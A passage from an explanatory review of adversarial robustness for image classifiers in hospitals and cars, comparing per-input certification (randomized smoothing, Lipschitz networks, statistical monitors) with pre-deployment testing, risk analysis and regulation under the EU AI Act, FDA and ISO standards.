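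Verification programs also make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples flipped the network's answer on one computer but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. They therefore scored the VNN-COMP competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one in a million when checking counterexamples. With the tolerance, the number of wrong or unsupported results rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. 19 of NNV's 190 proofs on CIFAR-100 were false. α,β-CROWN had no wrong results under either rule. The organisers scheduled the next competition for July 2026, so the programs may have improved since.

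### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found a way to certify a decision without analysing the network at all, which they described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of the input and adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every number in each copy. It runs the network on all the copies and answers with the class that gets the most votes. Let $p$ be a lower confidence bound on the probability that the network gives this class on a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, no change to the input with an $\ell_2$ size below

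$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes about 2. If $p$ is not above one half, the system declines to answer.

The formula follows from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the input. An attacker who changes the input moves the whole cloud without altering its shape. The network divides the space of images into regions, and a share $p$ of the cloud lies in the winning region. For a given $p$, the winning class loses votes fastest when the region's boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's direction. That boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre of the cloud. Once the attacker has moved the cloud that far, the boundary passes through its centre and the vote is tied. Because this is the worst case, the radius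 is valid for every network, whatever its size or design.

The radius depends heavily on the number of copies, even when they all agree. If the true probability of the winning class is $p$, the chance that $n$ copies all vote for it is $p^n$. The lower bound on $p$ at 99.9% confidence is the value at which this chance equals 0.001, which is $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this gives the following radii. The last column shows the largest change each radius covers when all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph change by the same amount.

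| Noisy copies | Lower bound $p$ | Certified $\ell_2$ radius | Equal change everywhere, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.375 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 4.4 |

A thousand times as many forward passes make the radius about two and a half times as large. A radius of 1.25 would take 24 million copies, and the model would again have to assign every one to the same class. If it assigns 1% of 100,000 copies to another class, the radius falls from 0.95 to 0.57.

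The radius grows in proportion to $\sigma$, but more noise also hides more of the detail that the network needs to classify the image. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise already moves a typical pixel by about 64 of the 255 grey levels. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported that 49% of photographs were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by first cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise.

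These figures are impressive, but the guarantee is limited. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, a radius of 0.95 covers a change of only 0.6 grey levels if every pixel changes equally, so an attack that changes every pixel by one grey level falls outside the guarantee. The confidence level also applies to each certificate separately. A hospital that issued 1,000 certificates a day at 99.9% confidence could expect up to one a day to overstate its radius, although this would matter only if someone had attacked that scan.

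### Networks whose scores cannot change quickly

Some researchers design networks with a known limit on how far the scores can move when the input changes, so a verification program doesn't have to compute it. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its list of class scores never moves further than its input does, with both distances measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

The certificate then follows from the inequality that Kalita and Singh used for mild image alterations. To flip a decision, an attacker must move the scores far enough to close the logit margin $g(x)$, which requires a movement of at least $g(x)/\sqrt{2}$. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the image must move at least as far as the scores do. No change smaller than

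$$R = \frac{g(x)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

can therefore flip the decision. If "tumour" scores 0.9 and "no tumour" scores 0.7, the margin is 0.2 and the certified radius is 0.141, or 36/255. The forward pass that produces the answer also produces the certificate, and the only extra work is a subtraction and a division.

Ngnawé and colleagues use this same logit margin as a score, but on a 1-Lipschitz network it sets a minimum distance to the nearest flip for every input, so margin consistency isn't needed. The system may unnecessarily reject a robust image that has a small logit margin, but it can never certify a fragile one at the chosen radius.

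Any network with a known limit $K$ on how fast its scores change could in principle give such a certificate, with a radius $K$ times smaller. One simple way to find $K$ is to multiply the limits of the separate layers. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful, even though the network's true limit may be far lower. Designers therefore use layers based on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing distances, so the limits multiply to 1 and the bound stays tight.

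This restricts what the network can do. Image networks normally mix neighbouring pixels with convolutions, which replace each pixel by a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly also reversing the sign of its pixel values. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. They also found a way to keep matrices orthogonal during training with less computation, which let them build versions with up to two billion parameters.

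*Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, the 2021 work on models that leave a strip between classes, shows how to make certification part of the model's output. Its design, known as GloRo, adds an extra class that means "not certified". If class $i$ has the highest score and $K_{ij}$ limits how fast the gap between classes $i$ and $j$ can change, the score of the extra class is

$$s_\bot = \max_{j \ne i}\,(s_j + \epsilon K_{ij}).$$

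The method raises each competing class's score by the most an attacker could gain for it over the predicted class within the perturbation budget. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a budget of 36/255, this increase is 0.2. If the predicted class still scores highest, the decision is certified. Otherwise the model chooses an extra class, "not certified", and gives no answer. Because "not certified" is never the correct label, training penalises the model whenever it chooses that class, which pushes it to leave wide margins around the training images.

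### What certification costs in accuracy

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks, including BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025). Certified accuracy here is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius. The developers added synthetic images to the training data for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only BRONet's developers did so for ImageNet.

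| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported |
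| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, the best certified network is now about two percentage points less accurate on clean photographs than the undefended network on RobustBench. The gap is much wider on harder tasks. Ordinary ImageNet networks of moderate size classify around 80% of photographs correctly, compared with 57% for a LipNeXt with two billion parameters. Increasing network size has also helped less than the headline result suggests. Hu and colleagues report a gain of about three points over earlier work at 36/255, but BRONet, with 86 million parameters, comes within half a point of their result when trained with synthetic images.

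The radii are small, too. The usual $\ell_2$ budget in attack research on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and even 108/255 is 0.42. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one number by 36 grey levels, or all the numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about two thirds of a level each. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues also trained a network for a radius of 1. Its clean accuracy fell to 41.0%, and 22.4% of photographs were certified and correct, still well above the 14.2% for the earlier network in their comparison.

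Developers can trade accuracy for a larger radius. In the same comparison, a 2022 network called AOL certified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 108/255, more than any LipNeXt model trained without synthetic data, but it classified only 71.6% of clean photographs correctly. A hospital would have to decide how many extra mistakes on ordinary scans to accept for protection against larger attacks.

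The gap between clean and certified accuracy also creates work for an operator who acts only on certified decisions. With LipNeXt on ImageNet at 36/255, the system would not act on at least 15.8% of photographs it had classified correctly, and someone would have to handle them.

### Sampling without a proof

Aviation regulators accept the most serious kind of failure only if its probability is no more than about one in a billion per operating hour. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, consider formal proofs too hard to scale to the networks that aircraft might use. As a compromise, they propose a statistical monitor that checks each output separately and passes doubtful ones to a person.

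The monitor makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of the input and counts how many get the same answer as the original. An adversarial image often lies in a small region of the wrong class, so many of the random changes should move it back out. If the count is above a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Engineers choose the size of the random changes and the threshold beforehand by testing the monitor on untouched images and on images attacked with PGD, a standard attack that improves a perturbation over many small steps. They do this separately for each class because some classes are much more stable than others.

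Katz and colleagues tested the monitor on two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, with an attack budget of 0.005, or a little over one grey level. On ResNet, it caught 88% to 99% of attacked photographs, depending on the class, compared with 43% to 57% for an earlier detector. But it also flagged untouched photographs that the network had classified correctly, from 1% of frogs to 49% of cats, with an average of 27% across the ten classes. These photographs would have gone to a human unnecessarily.

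A second version accepts an answer if the count is very high, labels the input adversarial if the count is very low, and otherwise reports "unknown", so that a person needs to look only at the unknown inputs. Its stated precision is based on attacked and untouched images being equally common. If attacks were rare in practice, most of the images it labelled adversarial would be untouched.

Katz and colleagues call this certification, but the monitor doesn't prove a radius within which the answer can't change. If all 1,000 copies agree, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of random changes would alter the answer. Supporting a figure of one in a billion would take about three billion copies, and the result would still cover only random changes, not a deliberate attack. Randomized smoothing gets a real guarantee from similar sampling because it uses the copies'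 vote as its decision. Katz and colleagues keep the network's original answer, so the theorem behind that guarantee doesn't apply. They concede that their results as a whole don't meet aerospace standards, but claim that the results for the best classes do. That claim is hard to accept because the monitor missed about 1% of 452 attacked images labelled as frogs.

### Retraining changes how many decisions get a certificate

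The variation that Le and Cao measured between training runs is a practical problem for anyone who plans around certificates. On handwritten digits, the share of images that α,β-CROWN could certify differed by about 83 percentage points between the best and worst of their ten networks. On the photographs of Martian frost, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

Le and Cao then looked at 11 papers that claim to improve certified robustness, including the one on LipNeXt. The largest gains ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 percentage points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements may be no larger than the variation between seeds.

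Their evidence doesn't fully support this. They used ordinary training, whereas the papers they criticise use methods designed to make networks certifiable, whose results may vary much less. They also tested budgets where the results are most sensitive. On the digits, the average certified share dropped from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so two networks that differ slightly in robustness would have very different shares certified at 0.007. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with networks like LipNeXt to find out how much of the published progress is real. Until then, the missing confidence intervals are a fair criticism.

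Each certificate applies to one network and one input, so the variation does not weaken it. In a way the variation supports the case for certifying each decision, since the share of inputs certified on one network is a poor guide to the share on its successor. But it could disrupt an operator's staffing. If a hospital retrained its model on new scans, the share of patients whose scans needed a doctor's review might rise sharply even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

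### A certified answer can be wrong

The most obvious objection to this approach is that a certificate shows only that an answer stays the same under small changes to the input, not that it is correct. A model that labels every scan "no tumour" is locally robust everywhere, at any radius. If 1% of patients have tumours, this model has a certified accuracy of 99% but is worthless because it misses every tumour.

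Certification's defenders can reply that they never meant it to replace ordinary testing. As the opening section showed, an attacker who stayed within the certified radius cannot have changed the answer, so the model would have made any error the system accepts even without the attack. A hospital can therefore measure the worst case on clean scans, without guessing what an attacker might do. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, the worst case would be 7.3 wrong answers per 100 images. The attacker could still make the system reject correct answers, which would leave wrong ones as a larger share of those it accepted.

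This reply is good as long as no change within the radius should alter the answer, but that may not be true for some medical images. Suppose a small nodule covers 25 pixels of a grey scan and is brighter than its surroundings by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. Erasing it changes the scan by $\sqrt{25 \times 0.1^2} = 0.5$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. A model certified on this scan at a radius of 0.95 must give the same answer with and without the nodule, so it must be wrong about one of the two scans. A model that got both right could not be certified at that radius, and the system would send every patient with such a nodule to a doctor. The radius must therefore be smaller than the smallest medically important change, so it cannot be set from the attacker's abilities alone.

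When engineers can specify the correct answer, formal verification can prove more than that the answer stays the same. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers describing the state of an aircraft, and the competition's ten properties for them include rules about which turn advice the network may give across a range of situations. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems. But no one has a formula for which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian or a tumour, so for images, verifiers usually check only that the answer stays the same near an example. Testing has to provide the evidence that the original answer was right.

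## The case for testing the model and the system before deployment

Many safety engineers would make testing the main safeguard and do most of it before anyone uses the system on a patient or a road. In their view, risk depends on the conditions of use as well as the system, so the same model could be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another. A misread scan harms a patient only if nobody catches the mistake, and how often that happens depends on which scans the hospital takes, who reads the output and what they do with it. To bound the risk before release, these engineers test the model under realistic conditions, add safeguards around it, and set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain already requires safety cases for nuclear power.

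From this point of view, a per-input check does not seem worthwhile. It takes computing time on every scan or frame, although attacks may be rare. It is also one more component that can fail. A developer may forget to refit its threshold after retraining the model, its software may contain errors, and an attacker may deliberately trigger flags to stop the system from working. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) also think that looking for the single worst change near an input is the wrong goal, because hardly any practical model will be free of such changes and every real application tolerates some risk. They prefer to estimate how often the model will fail in use and compare that figure with a limit.

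### Weighting failures by likelihood and damage

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, take their definition of risk from decision theory, where it means the average damage that a system's decisions cause. The tester divides the conditions of use into scenarios, such as clear weather, fog or an attack on a road sign. For each scenario $i$, the tester measures the average damage $\rho_i$ and gives it a weight $\alpha_i$ that reflects how often the scenario occurs. The overall risk is

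$$\rho = \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Schwerdtner and colleagues imagine a self-driving car in a city with frequent fog and rain, where there is a 0.1% chance that someone has altered a street sign using a transfer attack. Suppose that fog affects 10% of signs and makes the model misread 2% of those (both figures are invented), that the attack always succeeds, and that every misreading does one unit of damage. Fog then contributes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the risk and the attack contributes 0.001, so the engineers should work on fog first. If attackers choose signs where a misreading does ten times as much damage, the attack contributes 0.01, and the engineers should work on the attack first. Schwerdtner and colleagues therefore don't want testers simply to count errors. Missing a pedestrian on the road, for example, matters more than missing one in an area the car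 would not drive into.

The method stores the result of every test run, so a tester can change the weights later without running the model again. A carmaker that moved from a dry city to a foggy one would need new weights but might not need new tests. Results for separate scenarios also show what a defence has improved. In a trial on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, changing the training objective made the networks much more resistant to attacks but left their response to rain, fog, random noise and camera faults about the same. Adding noise and ordinary image alterations to the training data helped against both attacks and random noise.

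The trial tested the method of calculating risk more than it estimated any real risk. Schwerdtner and colleagues counted every changed answer as equally damaging, gave all the scenarios equal weight, and left realistic damage functions to others. The weight for attacks is the hardest to set. Weather records can show how often a city has fog, but the 0.1% for attacks in the example is only an assumption, and attacks don't happen at a steady rate like bad weather. If someone published an easy attack that worked on a popular car, the old weight could be wrong within days.

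### Combining how often inputs occur with how fragile they are

Dong and colleagues calculate the probability that a model will misclassify the next input it receives. Their method develops one that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) had introduced a few months earlier. It divides all possible inputs into small regions and needs two numbers for each. One is the probability $\mathrm{Op}_i$ that the next input falls in region $i$. Engineers call the full set of these probabilities the operational profile. The other is the share $\lambda_i$ of inputs in the region that the model gets wrong. The overall failure probability is then

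$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

The table applies this to an imaginary chest X-ray model with only three regions. All the numbers are invented.

| Type of scan | Share of scans | Wrong answers within the type | Contribution to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Taken at the bedside with a portable machine | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| Patient with a metal implant | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
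| All scans | 100% | | 0.47% |

The model gets about one scan in 213 wrong. A simple average of the three error rates would be 7.4%, which exaggerates the problem because it treats implants as if they were as common as standard scans. Suppose a specialist hospital buys the same model, and 10% of its patients have implants, 9% have bedside scans and 81% have standard ones. The failure probability rises to 2.26%, almost five times as high.

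In practice, the regions are much smaller. Every input in a region must have the same correct answer, or the tester could not tell which of the model's answers were wrong. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that in several standard image collections, images of different classes are always some distance apart. Half of that distance is typically three to seven times the usual perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, they estimate the half-distance at 0.106 per pixel and use regions that extend 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, in every direction.

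This may be too generous for medicine. The small nodule in the previous section's example was 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, so it could disappear within a region of that size. An estimate from a hospital's own scans might not reveal the problem either, because a collection seldom contains the same scan with and without the nodule.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, where the whole calculation is feasible. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, estimated from the collected data how often a new point would land in each, and tested the model on random points inside every cell. If a cell contained data from two classes, they assumed the model always failed there. If it contained no data, they treated the model's most common answer as correct.

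The estimated failure probabilities look too low. The method put the failure probability at 0.49%, but the model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong. On another set of points, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error was 8.0%. If the test points are typical of use, the test error is a fair estimate of the failure probability, so the two should be close. The empty cells may explain part of the gap. The correct answer for an empty cell is decided by the model's own votes, so when the model is wrong everywhere in the cell, its wrong answer is treated as correct and the cell counts as perfectly reliable.

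The reported upper limits also need checking. Dong and colleagues give a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899% for the first set of points, but their formula gives a limit of about 0.88% for that variance. The published figures agree only if the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations.

Images have too many regions to test them all. With regions 0.2 wide, a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 numbers would produce $5^{3072}$ regions, a figure more than 2,000 digits long. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images to a short list of features, use those features to estimate how common each kind of image is, and test the model around a limited sample. Each CIFAR-10 region took 6.7 seconds, so a developer could easily test 1,000 of them once before release, in just under two hours.

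The main difficulty is that the method does not account for deliberate attacks. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a region are equally likely, although a tester with evidence for another distribution could use that instead. An attacker would choose the one input that causes a mistake, and random sampling may almost never find it, as in the linear tumour example. The method's total therefore estimates accidental failures, and a developer concerned about attacks has to add a separate scenario for them and guess their frequency.

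### How much confidence a test can give

The failure rates in these sums come from samples, so a tester also has to say how far to trust them. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) run a statistical test on each image by drawing random changes within the budget and counting how many make the model wrong. They assume that more than a share $\kappa$ of all such changes would cause an error, and the image passes only if a count as low as the one observed would then have a probability of at most $\alpha$. With $\kappa$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 5%, an image passes if 299 random changes cause no error, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. An image does not pass if 2 of 30 changes cause an error, because a true error rate of 1% would produce two or fewer errors 99.7% of the time.

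Mu and Lim then combine the results for all the test images. If a share $q$ of them pass, the probability that the model correctly classifies a random change to a random image is at least

$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{q-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

At the default setting, where $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are both 10%, this guarantee cannot exceed 73.6% even if every image passes. To get a higher guarantee, a developer must choose stricter values and draw more samples. This is useful because, under earlier definitions, a developer could improve a model's score just by choosing looser values.

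On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best of six training methods reached a guarantee of just over 90%, and standard adversarial training reached slightly more than 80%. The best method trains a network to withstand most random changes instead of the worst one. Mu and Lim show that their measure equals ordinary accuracy on images with random noise added, which is why the best scores are well above the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench at the same budget.

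None of these figures comes close to the failure rates that engineers accept in safety-critical machinery, such as the aviation limit mentioned earlier. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million, a tester would need to run it on about three million inputs without an error, all drawn from the real conditions of use. The developer would have to repeat the test after retraining the model.

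In 2023, researchers tried to avoid such enormous tests by attacking the networks instead. They applied hundreds of combinations of attack and defence to networks for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and treated the rate of successful attacks as an upper estimate of failures in use. In every combination, this rate exceeded safety-critical limits by several orders of magnitude. However, it is not a good estimate of risk on the road or in a clinic. The researchers acknowledged that, because they divided the number of errors by the computing time, the same network would score worse on a faster computer. They also measured failures under constant attack, which hospitals are unlikely to face.

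### From the model to the whole process

A system can fail less often than the model inside it. Dong and colleagues work backwards from the accident to be avoided. A team of specialists lists the ways the system could depart from its intended behaviour, then draws a fault tree, a diagram showing which component failures, alone or together, would cause the accident. The team can then calculate how reliable each component, including the model, must be to keep the probability of the accident tolerable.

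Someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Dong and colleagues found no accepted figure for systems that contain machine learning, so they collected principles from other fields. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues expect the benchmark for many AI systems to be the average human driver or doctor.

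Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, apply similar methods to a hospital. They work in nuclear medicine at Bern University Hospital and take radiotherapy as their model because radiotherapy clinics already treat patients safely with complicated machines that can fail in many ways. They argue that robustness should be required of the whole clinical process, not just the software.

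In an example from Mercolli and colleagues, an AI system looks for tumours on a scan and a doctor decides on the treatment. The clinic scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to set its priorities. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. A wrong answer from a model that isn't robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest in the table. Its frequency score is only 3 because the researchers don't expect malicious attacks. If attacks were common enough to raise that score to 10, the total would be 800.

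The clinic can reduce the 240 without changing the model. If requiring a second doctor to approve each decision lowered the detection score from 10 to 2, the total would fall to 48. In the fault tree, a wrong treatment would then occur only if the model made a mistake and the doctors overlooked it. As a hypothetical example, if the model erred on 2% of scans and the doctors overlooked 5% of those errors, errors would go unnoticed on 0.1% of scans.

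That multiplication holds only if the 5% applies to the errors the model makes. Doctors who have already seen the model's answer may be less likely to notice what it missed. Mercolli and colleagues' table suggests this risk, since they rate faulty AI output as a more frequent cause of misinterpretation than ordinary human error. They also admit that the scores are subjective and question whether multiplying them makes sense. A car has no equivalent of a second doctor, though its designers can add other protections, such as a memory of signs the car has already detected.

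Testing the whole system may also reveal failures that tests of the model miss. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to find out what a robustness audit should cover. They point out that a model's interactions with the software, data feeds and services around it can cause failures. Test results also go out of date when the data, the model or the conditions change. An operator therefore has to keep monitoring after release, which weakens the claim that testing in advance avoids the running costs of a per-input check.

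### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It names adversarial examples and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use them. A per-input check could be one such measure, but the article does not require one, and the evidence it calls for concerns the system rather than individual inputs.

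It remains unclear how much evidence is enough. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise the article for setting no metrics or thresholds. According to the Act itself, benchmarks are lacking. When they wrote, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives a general overview of ways to assess neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues want developers to state which aspect of performance must remain stable and under what changes, and they call for separate standards for different fields. The vagueness could be expensive for developers. Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

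An amending law has given developers more time by postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these include medical devices that an outside body must assess, so Article 15 applies to them directly. Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, the official permission to sell a model of car. Under the 2024 text, the European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for these vehicles.

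In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses mainly on the device in its guidance, which is not binding. In its June 2025 cybersecurity guidance, the agency asks manufacturers for a threat analysis and security test results. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it lists inputs altered to deceive a model among the threats to consider. It also asks for evidence about the model itself, specifically its performance on data that represent the intended patients.

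For vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a function isn't good enough, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun. Manufacturers are supposed to search for dangerous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A separate standard covers cybersecurity. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the ISO 21448 approach to AI and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the training data, the model and its role in the vehicle. These two safety standards concern models and systems, and neither they nor the EU and FDA documents require a robustness assessment of every input in use.

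### An average and a single patient

Supporters of per-input checks accept testing, which they need to fit their own thresholds, but they argue that a bound on the average error rate does not protect individual cases. In the hypothetical hospital above, the model is wrong on 0.47% of scans, but a patient with an implant has a one in five chance of a wrong answer.

The testers can reply that their own table revealed the problem, and that the hospital can now send every scan with an implant to a doctor. But that rule is already a crude per-input check, because the hospital looks at each scan as it arrives to decide whether to trust the model. The rule works only for groups that somebody thought to test. It also wastes doctors' time, because four out of five of the implant scans needed no correction.

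Mu and Lim concede that nobody can know in advance whether an unseen input will have adversarial examples near it, and conclude that developers should report probabilities. Someone who favours per-input checks could accept the same premise but conclude that the system should examine each input when it arrives.

Such a check would still need a place in the safety case. In Mercolli and colleagues' table, it could lower the detection score of 10 for a model that isn't robust. The reduction would depend on how many of the model's wrong answers the check flagged, and it would miss some because some wrong answers are stable.

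## The case that small perturbations are the wrong danger to check for

Some security researchers doubt that small, deliberate changes to an input are much of a danger, though everyone in the dispute so far has treated them as one, even if rare. They see no reason why someone who wanted to crash a car or harm a patient would stop at a change of a few grey levels, and they expect real attacks to look quite different. Other researchers similarly object that there is no reason to expect an accidental change to be the smallest one that causes a wrong answer.

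### Which attacker needs an invisible change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make a change that no person could detect, and found no convincing case. They grouped attackers by the limits each kind would face in practice. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to introduce the fast gradient sign method four years earlier.

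| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Keep the content recognisable | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter, to viewers who don't mind some cropping |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Walking past a face recognition camera in disguise while guards watch |
| Deliver a particular content | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
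| Make an undetectable change to a given input | None found |

Most research on defences gives the attacker a randomly chosen input and allows any change whose norm stays under a fixed limit. The usual justification is that someone could subtly alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers have to design cars that cope with a missing sign anyway.

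Similarly, an attacker who can edit every pixel of a hospital scan could often replace it with another patient's scan. An invisible change is better for the attacker than a swap only if a person will also look at the image, but a radiologist who looked carefully would still see the tumour that the model missed. The attack would therefore work best where doctors glance at the scan but trust the model. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle change is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer.

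They also describe an attack with no perturbation, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. By RobustBench's CIFAR-10 figures, this takes about 19 attempts on average against the undefended network and 16 against the most robust one, because the robust network makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his dissent. For security, he thinks, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, repeat it and use it on other models. He would choose between two models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, the most robust CIFAR-10 model loses 1.10 percentage points of accuracy on the rest and gains 73.71 points on the attacks. It comes out ahead when

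$$73.71\,p > 1.10\,(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 1.5%. For an adversarially trained model in the paper, the figure was 7.1%. Few hospitals would expect one scan in 68 to be an attack, so the case for the robust model depends on attacks doing much more damage than ordinary mistakes.

### What attackers do instead

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how people attack machine-learning systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, about 9,000 pages fell too close to the detector's decision boundary to be classified with confidence, so experts had to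 examine them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used simple, decades-old tricks.

This detector already had a kind of per-input check, since it referred pages near its decision boundary to experts. But that limits the evidence, because the experts would never have seen a page that an attacker had pushed far past the boundary.

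Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The early layers block attackers who need many attempts, and few events reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. Spammers get a delayed response that reflects several layers, so they learn little about any single model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries.

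Apruzzese and colleagues' explanation is that attackers choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources, which is rarely computing gradients. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, similarly argues that breaking into the computer that stores a model is an easier way to steal it than reconstructing it from carefully chosen queries. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on a study of deployed systems with millions of users, concludes that defences for individual models have done little for security because real deployments often violate the defences' assumptions.

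But the absence of known cases is weak evidence, because a successful attack of this kind may go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that attackers may be computing gradients even though nobody can prove it. As late as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still relied on their finding when it called such attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. The industrial cases also come from phishing and spam, where attackers control the whole input, can try thousands of times and make money from volume. Someone who wants to harm one patient or one driver faces different constraints.

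### The nearest flip and the likely one

An attacker searches for the nearest change that flips a decision, but a worn sensor does not. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, therefore measure how likely a decision is to survive the changes that an input would undergo in real use. They call this real-world robustness:

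$$R(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim p_x}\left[f(x+\delta) = f(x)\right]$$

Here $p_x$ is the probability distribution of realistic changes to input $x$. The formula resembles the one for average-case robustness, but the changes are drawn from a model of their real causes instead of from within a fixed size limit. The distribution can also differ between inputs, as when a thermometer is less accurate at high temperatures.

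The input margin can be a poor guide to both $R(x)$ and average-case robustness because it doesn't measure how much of the space near an input belongs to another class. Natural changes may also be much more common in some directions than in others, which would make the margin a poor guide even for a linear classifier.

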